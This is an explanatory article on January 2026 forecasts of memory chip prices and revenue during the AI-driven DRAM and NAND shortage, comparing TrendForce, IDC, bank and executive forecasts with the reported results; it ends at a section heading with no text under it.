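# January 2026 Forecasts of Memory Chip Prices and of How Long the AI-Driven Shortage Would Last

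## The memory market at the start of 2026

Memory chips hold the data that a computer, phone or server is using or has stored. Their prices began to rise steeply in the second half of 2025, because companies building data centers for artificial intelligence wanted more memory than the industry could make. In January 2026 market researchers and chip executives forecast how much further prices would rise and how long the shortage would last. Their forecasts range from one type of chip to the whole market and from a single quarter to two years, and they did not all mean the same thing by "shortage."

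### The chips and their makers

Two types of memory chip matter here. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is fast working memory that loses its data when the power goes off. NAND flash is the storage memory in solid-state drives and phones, and keeps its data without power. DRAM is the larger business. The market research firm TrendForce, in *AI Architecture Evolution Set to Drive Memory Market Revenue* (2026), put 2025 revenue at $165.7 billion for DRAM and $69.7 billion for NAND flash.

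High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips placed beside an AI processor so that data reaches the processor quickly. All other DRAM is called conventional DRAM. It includes DDR5, the current standard in PCs and servers, and the low-power versions used in phones. Forecasters sometimes quote a blended price, which is the average across conventional DRAM and HBM.

Three companies make nearly all of the world's DRAM: Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Their shares of DRAM revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 were 36%, 32.1% and 22.4%, respectively, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026). Nanya of Taiwan was next with 1.8%, according to the company table in Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ*. SK Hynix leads in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with more than half of the market, while Samsung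 has just over a quarter and Micron much of the rest, according to TrendForce figures reported by TechSpot. With so few sellers, each company's production decisions change the supply for all buyers.

### Why AI demand raises the price of ordinary memory

Demand for HBM makes phones more expensive, even though phones contain no HBM, because HBM and conventional DRAM compete for the same silicon wafers and cleanrooms. A bit of HBM also uses far more wafer than a bit of DDR5. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put this trade ratio at 3 to 1. Micron's business chief, Sumit Sadana, told CNBC that the company gives up three bits of conventional memory for every bit of HBM it makes, according to Channel Insider's *Global Memory Shortage Deepens Amid AI Surge*.

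Suppose a fab (a chip factory) can make 100 units of conventional DRAM a month, and its owner decides to make 10 units of HBM as well. Those 10 units take up capacity that would have produced 30 units of conventional DRAM. The fab now makes 70 units of conventional DRAM and 10 of HBM, so its total output, measured in bits, falls from 100 units to 80. Conventional DRAM can therefore become scarcer even if no production line closes and demand for phones and laptops stays the same.

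The ratio comes from Micron, which told investors that it rises with each later generation of HBM. Micron also forecast that the HBM market would grow from about $35 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2028, two years sooner than it had expected. If both statements are right, the shortage of conventional DRAM will get worse each year until the makers add cleanroom space. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that new fabs for conventional chips were not due before 2027 or 2028.

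The forecasters expected memory supply to grow in 2026, but demand to grow faster. The market research firm IDC expected supply to grow by 16% for DRAM and 17% for NAND flash, and Micron expected industry shipments of both to rise by about 20%. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) called the contest for wafers "a zero-sum game". That is fair for wafers in the short run but too strong for memory as a whole, because newer production processes get more bits out of each wafer.

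AI data centers also need memory other than HBM. Late in 2025 the cloud providers, companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon that run large data centers, extended their orders beyond AI servers to general-purpose servers, which use conventional DRAM. TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) reported that because cloud providers would accept higher prices, makers of other devices had to raise their own offers to get any supply.

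The pressure on NAND flash, which has no equivalent of the 3-to-1 trade, came from data centers buying solid-state drives and from makers favoring products with better margins. In *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026), TrendForce described suppliers moving output from laptop drives to data center drives.

### Contract prices, spot prices and the arithmetic of a rise

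Memory makers sell most of their output at a contract price, which they negotiate with large buyers, usually for a quarter. The spot price is what a buyer pays on the open market for immediate delivery. According to the *FAQ* of DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price-tracking unit, about 5–10% of DRAM output goes to the spot market, mainly to companies that assemble chips into memory modules. The spot price is usually above the contract price when supply is short, and below it when sellers are clearing excess stock.

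The gap between contract and spot prices was wide at the end of 2025. In Michigan Public's *Memory loss* (2025), TrendForce's Avril Wu said that manufacturers were paying 50% more for DRAM than in the previous quarter, and two to three times more if they wanted the chips sooner. The two prices can also move in opposite directions. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Mar. 2026* (2026) recorded soaring contract prices for PC memory in the same quarter that weak retail sales pulled spot prices down. Anyone who checks a forecast of contract prices against a chart of spot or retail prices can therefore be wrong even about whether contract prices rose or fell.

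DRAMeXchange estimates contract prices by surveying manufacturers, distributors and device makers, and it leaves out special deals between sellers and a small group of strategic customers.

The size of a price rise also depends on the periods compared. A quarter-on-quarter rise compares one three-month period with the one before it, while a year-on-year rise compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. Suppose a module costs $100 throughout one year, then rises 50% in the first quarter of the next year and 10% in each quarter after that. In the fourth quarter it costs about $200, which is up 10% quarter on quarter and about 100% year on year.

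| Quarter | Price | Rise on the previous quarter | Rise on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $150.00 | 50% | 50% |
| Second | $165.00 | 10% | 65% |
| Third | $181.50 | 10% | 82% |
| Fourth | $199.65 | 10% | 100% |

By the fourth quarter, the quarterly rise has slowed from 50% to 10%, but the yearly rise has reached its peak of 100%. The average price over the second year is about $174, which is 74% above the first year's average. The same module can therefore be correctly described as up 10%, 74% or 100%. Had the price risen 50% in all four quarters, it would have ended the year at about $506.

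Reports in January gave price increases both for a single quarter and for most of a year. The news report *Unprecedented Memory Shortage Gives Chipmakers Sustained Boost* cited TrendForce as saying that some memory prices had more than doubled since February 2025. This is consistent with a rise of about 50% in one quarter because it covers the longer period.

### The market as the year opened

TrendForce found that contract prices of conventional DRAM rose 45–50% in the fourth quarter of 2025, and blended prices rose 50–55%. DRAM revenue for the quarter was $53.58 billion, up 29.4% from the third quarter. TrendForce put the largest quarterly rises in earlier upswings at around 35%.

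On 29 October, a month into the quarter, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast increase in conventional DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23% and called a further upward revision likely. The final increase was more than double the revised forecast.

The fourth-quarter figures need some care as a starting point, because TrendForce put the quarter's DRAM price rise at 53–58% in its January release, higher than either range it published in February. The blended price also rose more than the conventional one, which is a little strange because TrendForce describes HBM contract prices as less volatile than those of conventional DRAM. A shift in the mix toward HBM, which costs more per bit, could explain this, though TrendForce gives no explanation.

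The makers' average selling prices rose much less than the contract figures: about 40% at Samsung, in the mid-20s at SK Hynix and about 17% at Micron. TrendForce attributes SK Hynix's lower figure to its larger share of HBM, and Micron's to having negotiated its contracts earlier than the Korean companies. This difference matters for reading the forecasts because a 50% rise in contract prices refers to newly agreed prices in TrendForce's survey, and a maker's average selling price can rise much less.

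By the start of 2026, most of the year's memory supply was already committed to customers. SK Hynix announced in October that it had customers for its entire 2026 output of DRAM and NAND flash, as The Star's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix offers bullish outlook after record quarterly profit* (2025) reported. Samsung had buyers for the HBM it would make in 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and Micron had agreed on both price and volume for all of its 2026 HBM. Selling out the year's supply does not fix the price of ordinary memory, however, because a buyer can reserve a quantity of conventional DRAM and still face a new price each quarter.

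TrendForce had described memory makers' DRAM inventories in November as almost depleted. Estimates of the shortfall varied. Wu told Michigan Public that demand exceeded supply by 10%. EMSNow's *Micron Reveals Three Culprits Behind Memory Crunch* reported that Micron could meet only around 55–60% of its core customers' demand. TrendForce's *Memory Shortages Reportedly Spark CSP Buying Spree* (2026), citing the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times*, reported that large module makers were getting 30–50% of the chips they had asked for, and most phone and PC brands 50–70% of their planned supply.

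These figures may be compatible. Suppliers served cloud providers first, so a modest shortfall across the whole market could leave a large one for other buyers. Buyers who expect rationing also have a reason to order more than they need, which would make the unfilled share of orders overstate the real shortfall.

### What it means for a shortage to last

When an executive forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027, the statement can mean any of the following:

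1. Buyers will be unable to get the quantities they order until then (the supply test).
2. Prices will go on rising until then (the rising-price test).
3. Prices will stay above their old level until then (the price-level test).

The three conditions need not end together. Early in January the retail price of high-end DDR5 kits stopped climbing, with 64 gigabytes costing around $900. TechRadar attributed the pause more to buyers' limited willingness to pay than to any improvement in the market. The shortage of those kits had ended by the rising-price test but plainly not by the price-level test. The supply test is harder to apply here, because a high enough price will always reduce orders to what the makers can deliver, and shelves may be full because people have given up buying.

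In one IDC forecast, price rises would stop well before prices fell. Jitesh Ubrani, a research manager there, told the technology site The Register that prices would stop rising but would not fall substantially before late 2027, according to a summary that NewMaxx (2026) reposted in *Memory supply bottlenecks to drive PC price hikes and spec reductions*. On 26 February, IDC (2026) addressed all three conditions. It expected supply problems to last through 2026 and probably well into 2027. It also expected price rises to slow in the second half of 2026 but continue, and prices to stay above 2025 levels throughout the period its model covered.

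The price-level test also needs a baseline, and "2025 levels" is ambiguous because prices rose so much during that year. A chip could fall back to its December 2025 price and still cost far more than it had that spring. Under the stricter reading, the baseline is the price before the steep rises of late 2025.

### The January forecasts

The forecasters fall into two groups with different interests. TrendForce, IDC and DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, sell or publish market research, while the executives work for companies that gain from the boom. Bloomberg Government's *Micron Says AI-Driven Memory Crunch Is ‘Unprecedented’* (2026) reports an interview in which Manish Bhatia, who runs operations at Micron, repeated the company's December outlook. *AI data centers are snapping up memory chips* (Lee, 2026) relays what Sassine Ghazi, the head of the chip-design software company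 Synopsys, told CNBC. *Memory shortages to persist through 2026 as AI server demand surges* (NewMaxx, 2026) reposts the DIGITIMES outlook, and *The Global Memory-Chip Shortage Will Cost Us All* (Mims, 2026) quotes an analyst named Hwang. The dates below are publication dates.

| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | DIGITIMES | DRAM and NAND flash stay tight through 2026, pushing prices higher | NewMaxx |
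| 5 January | TrendForce | First-quarter contract prices rise 55–60% for conventional DRAM and 33–38% for NAND flash, quarter on quarter | TrendForce |
| 7 January | Industry sources in *Commercial Times* | Tight supply probably persists into 2027 | TrendForce |
| January | TrendForce, cited by CNBC | Average DRAM prices rise 50–55% in the first quarter | Channel Insider |
| 15 January | Jitesh Ubrani, IDC | No substantial price decline before late 2027, only a halt in increases | NewMaxx |
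| 16 January | Hwang, analyst | Rapid price rises for now; prices hard to gauge beyond mid-2027 | Mims |
| 19 January | Manish Bhatia, Micron | The shortage lasts beyond 2026 | Bloomberg Government |
| 22 January | TrendForce | DRAM and NAND flash contract prices rise through 2027; memory revenue reaches $551.6 billion in 2026 and $842.7 billion in 2027 | TrendForce |
| 27 January | Sassine Ghazi, Synopsys | The shortage continues through 2026 and 2027 | Lee |

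## TrendForce and CNBC: a rise of 50–55% in one quarter

Around 10 January 2026, CNBC reported that TrendForce expected average DRAM prices to rise 50–55% in the first quarter over the fourth quarter of 2025. TrendForce analyst Tom Hsu called a rise of that size unprecedented. The forecast did not extend past March. It turned out to be far too low, and TrendForce had raised it steeply by the start of February.

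### One quarter, not the whole of 2026

A buyer who mistook the forecast for a yearly one would have budgeted too little. Suppose, for simplicity, that the blended DRAM price had been $100 in each of the first three quarters of 2025, although it actually varied. The fourth-quarter rise of 50–55% takes it to about $153, which makes the 2025 average about $113. A second rise of the same size takes it to about $233 in the first quarter of 2026. Even if the price then stayed there until December, DRAM would cost about 106% more in 2026 than it did on average in 2025. A budget based on prices 50–55% above the 2025 average would have been about a quarter too small, even if TrendForce had been exactly right.

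SemiMedia, an electronics trade site, misstated the baseline of TrendForce's next forecast. It wrote that TrendForce expected conventional DRAM prices to rise 90–95% "from 2025 levels", but TrendForce was comparing the first quarter of 2026 with the fourth quarter of 2025 only. Samsung's results indicate how much the baseline matters. Samsung said its prices rose 90% in the first quarter alone, according to Fortune (2026), while TrendForce News' *Memory 1Q26 Price Surge* (2026) reported that Samsung's average memory price, for DRAM and NAND flash together, was about 146% above the 2025 average.

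Hsu's "unprecedented" is right compared with earlier upswings, in which the largest quarterly rises were around 35%, but less clearly right if the quarter that had just ended is included. The table in Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026), which reproduces TrendForce's numbers, shows a blended rise of 50–55% for the fourth quarter of 2025 and a forecast of the same rise for the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce expected only conventional DRAM prices to rise faster than in the previous quarter.

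### Why TrendForce had two figures for the same quarter

In its 5 January release, TrendForce forecast a rise of 55–60% in conventional DRAM contract prices, 5 percentage points more than the figure CNBC reported a few days later. TrendForce also forecast rises of more than 60% for server DRAM and 33–38% for NAND flash. CNBC's lower figure was almost certainly neither a downgrade nor a reporter's mistake.

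The two DRAM lines in Evertiq's table show 55–60% for "Conventional DRAM" and 50–55%, the range on CNBC, for "HBM Blended." The second line covers all DRAM, though its label could also mean an average across different kinds of HBM. This is clear because the line also shows 50–55% for the fourth quarter of 2025, the same figure that TrendForce's release of 26 February gives for conventional DRAM and HBM combined. CNBC's phrase "average DRAM prices" is therefore a fair description.

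The arithmetic supports this less neatly. If the mix of chips stays the same, the blended rise is a weighted average:

blended rise = (1 − *h*) × conventional rise + *h* × HBM rise

Here *h* is HBM's share of DRAM revenue in the starting quarter. Micron's estimate of the HBM market in 2025 (about $35 billion) and TrendForce's figure for all DRAM revenue ($165.7 billion) put *h* at about 21% for that year. If conventional DRAM prices rose 57.5%, the middle of TrendForce's range, and HBM prices did not change, the blended rise would be about 45%. Including HBM does lower TrendForce's forecast, to 50–55%, but by less than flat HBM prices would. For the blended rise to reach 52.5%, the middle of that range, HBM prices would have had to rise by about a third, and TrendForce published nothing about HBM that suggests such a rise.

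A shift in the mix toward HBM may explain the difference, as it may for the fourth quarter. A shift from an older generation of HBM to a more expensive one may also explain it. TrendForce News reported that Samsung began volume shipments of HBM4, the newest generation, in February. HBM's share of revenue had probably also fallen below 21% by the end of 2025, because conventional prices had risen so much. TrendForce's releases do not give the weights, so the matching labels are stronger evidence than the arithmetic for identifying CNBC's figure.

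TrendForce based its January forecast mostly on how suppliers were allocating their output. US cloud providers had been bringing their orders forward since late 2025, and suppliers had so little stock left that shipments could grow only as fast as wafer output. TrendForce expected prices to rise even for products with weakening demand. Notebook shipments were falling, but suppliers had cut deliveries to PC makers, some of which turned to module makers and paid more. Demand for graphics memory had softened after Nvidia lowered its sales targets for the RTX 6000 series, but prices still rose because graphics memory shares process technologies with DDR5. Phone makers kept buying heavily in their slow season because they expected higher prices later.

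### Why "AI memory" is the wrong name for it

HBM, which is what "AI memory" usually means, largely missed the price boom of early 2026, so describing the forecast as a rise in the price of "AI memory" would be misleading.

The reason is that the makers price HBM by the year, so its contract prices could not keep up with a market that was changing every quarter, as TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) explained in June. Bargaining over 2026 supply also began before the shortage. Nvidia opened talks with the three makers in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). The early 2026 prices for HBM3e, the generation then in widest use, were well below those of 2025.

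By December TrendForce thought suppliers had regained enough bargaining power to reopen those contracts, and it expected the average HBM3e price to rise slightly in 2026. That does not seem to have happened, at least for the largest seller. On 1 June, TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) reported that "declining HBM contract prices in 2026" had held back SK Hynix's average price. The three makers' DRAM revenue in the first quarter fits this. It grew by 62.5% at SK Hynix, which had the largest share of HBM in its shipments, by 81.6% at Micron, and by 93.4% at Samsung, which earned the most from server DRAM.

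However, two days after the June release, the summary of TrendForce's *2Q26 HBM Market Dynamics and Forecast* (2026) listed HBM3e contract prices as rising because supply was tight. In February, Counterpoint Research's *Memory Prices Surge Up to 90 From Q4 2025* (2026) had also mentioned rising prices for some HBM3e products. Prices could have both fallen and risen if the yearly contracts for 2026 were priced below those for 2025, while buyers who wanted extra HBM during the year paid more for it. This is a guess, as TrendForce does not say so. None of these sources shows HBM prices rising nearly as fast as those of ordinary memory.

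One result was that server DDR5 began to earn makers more than HBM. HBM3e had once cost four to five times as much as server DDR5, but TrendForce estimated that by the first quarter of 2026 a wafer made into 64-gigabyte DDR5 server modules brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM. The estimate accounts for chip size and the share of chips that work. Counterpoint Research dated the reversal a quarter earlier, but it compared operating margins, not revenue per wafer.

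TrendForce's revised February forecast showed the largest increase for PC DRAM, the memory in ordinary laptops and desktops. It put PC DRAM up 105–110% and server DRAM up 88–93%, according to the table in Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026). The term "AI memory" still partly describes the cause, because AI data centers bought a great deal of the conventional server DRAM.

### From 40% to more than 90% in five weeks

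The 50–55% figure was one of a series of quickly rising forecasts. On 28 December, Michigan Public carried a forecast from TrendForce's Avril Wu that DRAM prices would rise another 40% in the coming quarter. Wu did not say whether this included HBM, so part of the increase to 55–60% a week later may come from a difference in which products were counted.

TrendForce kept revising its forecasts during January. Constellation Research's *Memory price surge may crimp on-premise AI, data center deployments* (2026), published on 20 January, reported that TrendForce projected 80% increases for PC and server DRAM, presumably for the first quarter. Two days later, TrendForce was forecasting increases of 55–60% for NAND flash, according to I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*. So the big revision of 2 February partly collected changes that TrendForce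 had already made.

That revision came in TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026), which raised the forecast for conventional DRAM from 55–60% to 90–95% and warned that it might go higher still. The blended forecast went from 50–55% to 80–85%. TrendForce gave two main reasons:

- PC shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025 had beaten expectations, which left PC memory short across the market. Even the biggest PC makers, which had guaranteed allocations, were running down their stocks.
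- Large cloud providers and server makers in North America and China were still negotiating year-long supply agreements in January, and they were competing for the same limited output.

Strong PC sales cannot explain the whole revision, because TrendForce also raised its forecast for server DRAM from more than 60% to around 90% and put both main types of phone memory at around 90%. All these products draw on the same memory makers' capacity, so a group of buyers that runs short can bid output away from the others. TrendForce said that makers of different devices were competing harder for allocations as the gap between supply and demand widened.

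TrendForce reported that memory makers were also converting some NAND flash production lines to DRAM because they expected DRAM to be very profitable, even though first-quarter orders for NAND flash far exceeded what they could produce. Meanwhile, cloud providers were stockpiling data center drives, and TrendForce expected the prices of those drives to rise 53–58% in the quarter.

The release also shows that some first-quarter contract prices were still unsettled a month into the quarter. US phone brands had begun settling their contracts late in 2025 and had finished most of them. Chinese phone brands had not yet completed their fourth-quarter contracts, and TrendForce expected little progress in their first-quarter talks until late February. The 2 February forecast was therefore partly a record of agreed prices and partly a prediction. This gave it an advantage over the 5 January forecast,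 which makes its accuracy less impressive.

Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, estimated on 5 February that memory prices had already risen 80–90% in the first quarter, driven mainly by server DRAM. The estimate measured prices to date and covered DRAM, NAND flash and HBM together, so it does not correspond exactly to either of TrendForce's DRAM forecasts. The blended forecast, at 80–85%, is the closer match. Counterpoint gave the example of a 64-gigabyte server module whose contract price rose from $450 in the fourth quarter to more than $900, a somewhat larger increase than TrendForce expected for server DRAM in general.

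Counterpoint had changed its view just as fast. In mid-January it was projecting a rise of 40–50% by the end of March, according to Mims. Two firms made nearly the same mistake and corrected it at nearly the same time, which suggests that the market moved in January and that TrendForce's survey was not unusually flawed. Because three companies make almost all DRAM, though, both firms are probably talking to many of the same people, which weakens this evidence.

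| Date | Measure | Rise in the first quarter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 December | DRAM, type not stated | 40% | Michigan Public |
| 5 January | Conventional DRAM | 55–60% | TrendForce |
| 5 January | Blended DRAM (the figure on CNBC) | 50–55% | Evertiq |
| Mid-January | Memory, type not stated | 40–50% | Mims, citing Counterpoint |
| 20 January | PC and server DRAM | 80% | Constellation Research, citing TrendForce |
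| 2 February | Conventional DRAM | 90–95% | TrendForce |
| 2 February | Blended DRAM | 80–85% | Evertiq |
| 5 February | DRAM, NAND flash and HBM, to date | 80–90% | Counterpoint Research |
| 1 June | Conventional DRAM, reported result | 93–98% | TrendForce |

### The result and the size of the miss

TrendForce reported in June that conventional DRAM contract prices rose about 93–98% in the first quarter, after rising 45–50% the quarter before. The two increases brought prices to 2.8 to 3 times their level in the third quarter of 2025.

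The forecast of 55–60% for conventional DRAM was 38 percentage points below the result of 93–98%, measured between the midpoints of the ranges. CNBC's 50–55% was 43 points below the same result, but the two aren't directly comparable because CNBC's figure is for a blended price that includes HBM, and the result excludes HBM. TrendForce's June release gives no result for the blended price. The nearest substitute is the February forecast for that price, which was 30 points higher than January's.

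A difference in percentage points also doesn't directly show what matters to a buyer, which is how much more the memory cost than the forecast implied. Under the January forecast, a chip that cost $100 in the fourth quarter should have cost about $157.50 in the first quarter. It cost about $195.50, which is 24% more. The table makes the same comparison for TrendForce's forecasts for two quarters, using the middle of each range. The fourth-quarter forecasts come from TrendForce's October release.

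| Forecast | Predicted rise | Later figure | Gap in points | Excess over the forecast price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter, conventional, before 29 October | 8–13% | 45–50% | 37 | 33% |
| Fourth quarter, conventional, 29 October | 18–23% | 45–50% | 27 | 22% |
| First quarter, conventional, 5 January | 55–60% | 93–98% | 38 | 24% |
| First quarter, conventional, 2 February | 90–95% | 93–98% | 3 | 2% |
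| First quarter, blended, 5 January | 50–55% | 80–85% (February forecast) | 30 | 20% |

All of these forecasts were too low, but in price terms TrendForce did better in the first quarter than in the fourth. Its early forecast was 24% too low, compared with 33% for the previous quarter. Its forecast a month into the quarter was almost right, while the October one had been 22% too low. Only two quarters, both in a market that was rising faster than anyone had seen, are little evidence of how TrendForce would do in a calmer one.

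Revenue provides a rough check on the missing blended price figure. DRAM revenue rose 81% in the first quarter, to $97 billion. TrendForce had expected the quantity shipped to be about flat, and at SK Hynix it was. If that held for the whole industry, the average price per bit rose about 80%, close to the February forecast. But the same check is far off for the fourth quarter, when revenue rose 29.4% and blended contract prices supposedly rose 50–55%. Makers may have recorded revenue from some of the higher prices agreed late in 2025 only in the first quarter, in which case the 81% includes part of that earlier price rise.

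The makers' figures again varied a lot. SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose about 65%, according to TrendForce News, while Samsung's pricing rose 90%. Both rises were smaller than the 93–98% rise in contract prices, and the makers' averages had also risen less than contract prices in the fourth quarter. TrendForce's January forecast would look nearly right if it were checked only against SK Hynix's accounts.

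Other analysts also underestimated the rise. Brokers had estimated that average DRAM selling prices rose 60% in the quarter, but Digital Today inferred from Samsung's unexpectedly large profit that the real rise was bigger. TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) reported that average DRAM prices had exceeded the most extreme scenario analysts had modeled, which they called the "AI Stretch Case". It also reported that prices for some products rose nearly 100% year over year. That figure seems too low, since contract prices had almost tripled in two quarters, and TechInsights may have meant quarter over quarter.

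There is less evidence for NAND flash. SK Hynix's average NAND price rose by a percentage in the mid-70s, and Counterpoint Research reported that NAND flash prices had risen 80–90% by early February. Both figures are well above the 55–60% that TrendForce expected in February, and at least double the 33–38% it had expected on 5 January. Neither is a proper test of TrendForce's contract forecast, because the first is one company's average and the second comes from another firm's price tracker.

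## TrendForce's forecast for the whole year

On 22 January 2026, eleven days before it sharply raised its first-quarter price forecast, TrendForce forecast that revenue for the whole memory market would reach $551.6 billion in 2026 and $842.7 billion in 2027, up 53%. SemiMedia's *Global memory revenue set to jump in 2026 on AI demand* (2026) put the growth for 2026 at 134%, which is consistent with TrendForce's figures for 2025. The 2026 forecast consisted of $404.3 billion for DRAM, up 144%, and $147.3 billion for NAND flash, up 112%.

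The DRAM forecast was far too low. DRAM makers took in about $444 billion in the first nine months of the year.

### One big jump, then a gentle climb

TrendForce was specific only about first-quarter prices. It expected DRAM prices to rise more than 60% that quarter, with some products nearly doubling in price, and to keep rising for three more quarters. It expected NAND flash prices to rise 55–60% in the first quarter and to keep rising until December.

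TrendForce did not publish a forecast for each quarter, but a rough calculation shows how DRAM revenue could reach $404.3 billion for the year. Revenue was $53.58 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. If prices rose 60% and the quantity shipped stayed the same, revenue would reach about $85.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It would then have to grow about 11% in each later quarter to reach the forecast total.

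TrendForce assumed that memory makers could not add much output during the year. In November, TrendForce (2025) had explained that NAND flash suppliers were cautious after years of volatile markets and were spending their 2026 budgets on process upgrades and hybrid bonding, a way of joining chip layers directly, rather than on more capacity. In its January release, TrendForce described capacity as limited for memory in general and saw no sign of the shortage easing.

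*AI-Fueled Supercycle Propels Memory Market Revenue* (2026), which TrendForce published on 9 February, repeated the $551.6 billion figure and compared it with $218.7 billion for the foundries that make chips to other companies' designs. The $551.6 billion figure was already out of date, because a week earlier TrendForce had raised its forecast for the blended DRAM price to a first-quarter rise of 80–85%. If shipments stayed flat, that rise would bring quarterly DRAM revenue to about $98 billion, or about $391 billion over four quarters. Revenue for the year could then total only $404.3 billion if prices nearly stopped rising in March, which TrendForce did not expect.

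### Why revenue is an imperfect stand-in for price

Revenue depends on how much memory the makers ship as well as on what they charge:

revenue = bits shipped × average price per bit

If shipments grow 17% and the average price doubles, revenue grows 134%. A smaller price rise with larger shipments could produce the same growth. TrendForce's 134% was a forecast of revenue growth, so reading it as a price forecast would overstate the price rise it implied.

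IDC and Micron had expected supply to grow 16–20% for DRAM and 17–20% for NAND flash. At those growth rates, TrendForce's revenue forecasts implied that the average price of DRAM would rise 103–110% over the year and that of NAND 76–81%.

Even the average price per bit can mislead, because a maker that ships more HBM can report a higher average without raising any price. Growing shipments of HBM4 helped raise Samsung's average in the third quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

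HBM can also slow revenue growth. In the second quarter, SK Hynix's revenue rose 37.9%, compared with 63.4% at Samsung and 65.5% at Micron. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* attributed the gap to SK Hynix's large share of HBM, which limited the growth of its average price while conventional DRAM prices soared.

### Price forecasts for the full year

Banks did issue full-year price forecasts in January. On 7 January, Wallstreetcn's *Storage chip prices are out of control!* (2026) reported that Citigroup had raised its forecast for the 2026 increase in the average selling price of DRAM from 53% to 88%. Citigroup also raised its forecasts for NAND flash from 44% to 74% and for server DRAM from 91% to 144%. Nomura had earlier forecast increases of 46% for DRAM and 65% for NAND flash, and a memory market of $445 billion.

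The two banks disagreed mostly about demand. Nomura pointed to AI servers, general servers and the growth of HBM4. Citigroup added AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, and expected them to need a lot of ordinary server memory. On supply, Nomura argued that a lack of cleanrooms would prevent any substantial expansion before mid-2027, and that converting lines to a newer process would reduce wafer capacity by 10–15%.

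*AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026), published on 28 January, reported the consensus of analysts' estimates collected by Visible Alpha, a unit of S&P Global. The analysts expected conventional DRAM prices for the year to rise 116% at Samsung, 78% at SK Hynix and 54% at Micron. They expected HBM prices to rise only 8%, 1% and 22% respectively.

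| Date of report | Forecaster | DRAM price, 2026 over 2025 | NAND price, 2026 over 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Nomura | 46% | 65% | Wallstreetcn |
| 7 January | Citigroup | 88% | 74% | Wallstreetcn |
| 22 January | TrendForce, implied by its revenue forecast | 103–110% | 76–81% | TrendForce |
| 28 January | Analysts' consensus, conventional DRAM only | 54–116%, depending on the maker | not given | Jishnu and Ansari |

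All of these forecasts compare one year's average price with the previous year's. TrendForce's was near the top of the range, so it was bold for its time, though it looks low now.

Citigroup expected the price of a 64-gigabyte server module to rise 38% to $620 in the first quarter. Counterpoint Research, starting from almost the same price, put it at more than $900 by early February. Citigroup, the more aggressive of the two banks, was at least $280 too low on a product it had singled out for a steep rise.

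### DRAM revenue by quarter

DRAM revenue was $97 billion in the first quarter. It rose 59.5% to $154.7 billion in the second, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand*, and 24.5% to $192.6 billion in the third. The last column of the table below shows the path calculated above from TrendForce's January forecast, with a 60% jump followed by increases of 11% a quarter.

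| Quarter of 2026 | DRAM revenue | Rise on the previous quarter | Total for the year so far | Path implied in January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $97.0 billion | 81% | $97.0 billion | $85.7 billion |
| Second | $154.7 billion | 59.5% | $251.7 billion | $95.2 billion |
| Third | $192.6 billion | 24.5% | $444.3 billion | $105.8 billion |

If sales came in evenly through the third quarter, the industry passed TrendForce's full-year figure in mid-September.

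Little of the error came from the first quarter. Revenue was $11 billion above the implied path in that quarter, $60 billion above it in the second and $87 billion above it in the third. Had revenue grown 11% a quarter from the actual first-quarter figure, the year's total would have been about $458 billion, 13% above the forecast. TrendForce's larger mistake was underestimating growth in the second quarter. It seems to have expected the boom to slow after March, but revenue grew by more than 50% in the next three months.

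Shipments explain little of that growth. TrendForce reported that DRAM shipments, measured in bits, grew only modestly in the second quarter. It also reported that suppliers' inventories were at historic lows and that most of the extra output went to servers. Its assumption about supply was therefore largely accurate.

The increase also varied by maker. In the third quarter, revenue rose 43.4% at SK Hynix, 19.4% at Samsung and 10.4% at Micron, almost the reverse of the second-quarter order. TrendForce attributed SK Hynix's jump to sharp price increases on products for cloud customers. The Chinese maker CXMT nearly doubled its revenue in the second quarter, to $14.6 billion. That made it the fourth-largest DRAM maker, with a 9.5% share and more than five times the revenue of Nanya, which was fourth in the company table for late 2025.

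TrendForce's forecast for the whole memory market also looks certain to be too low. Fourth-quarter DRAM revenue of about $107 billion, little more than half the third-quarter figure, would be enough for DRAM alone to pass the $551.6 billion forecast for DRAM and NAND flash together. TrendForce expects DRAM contract prices, including HBM, to rise another 15–20% in the fourth quarter and shipments to grow. The price rise alone would bring DRAM revenue for the year to about $670 billion, about 66% above the January forecast for DRAM.

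### What happened to a $100 chip

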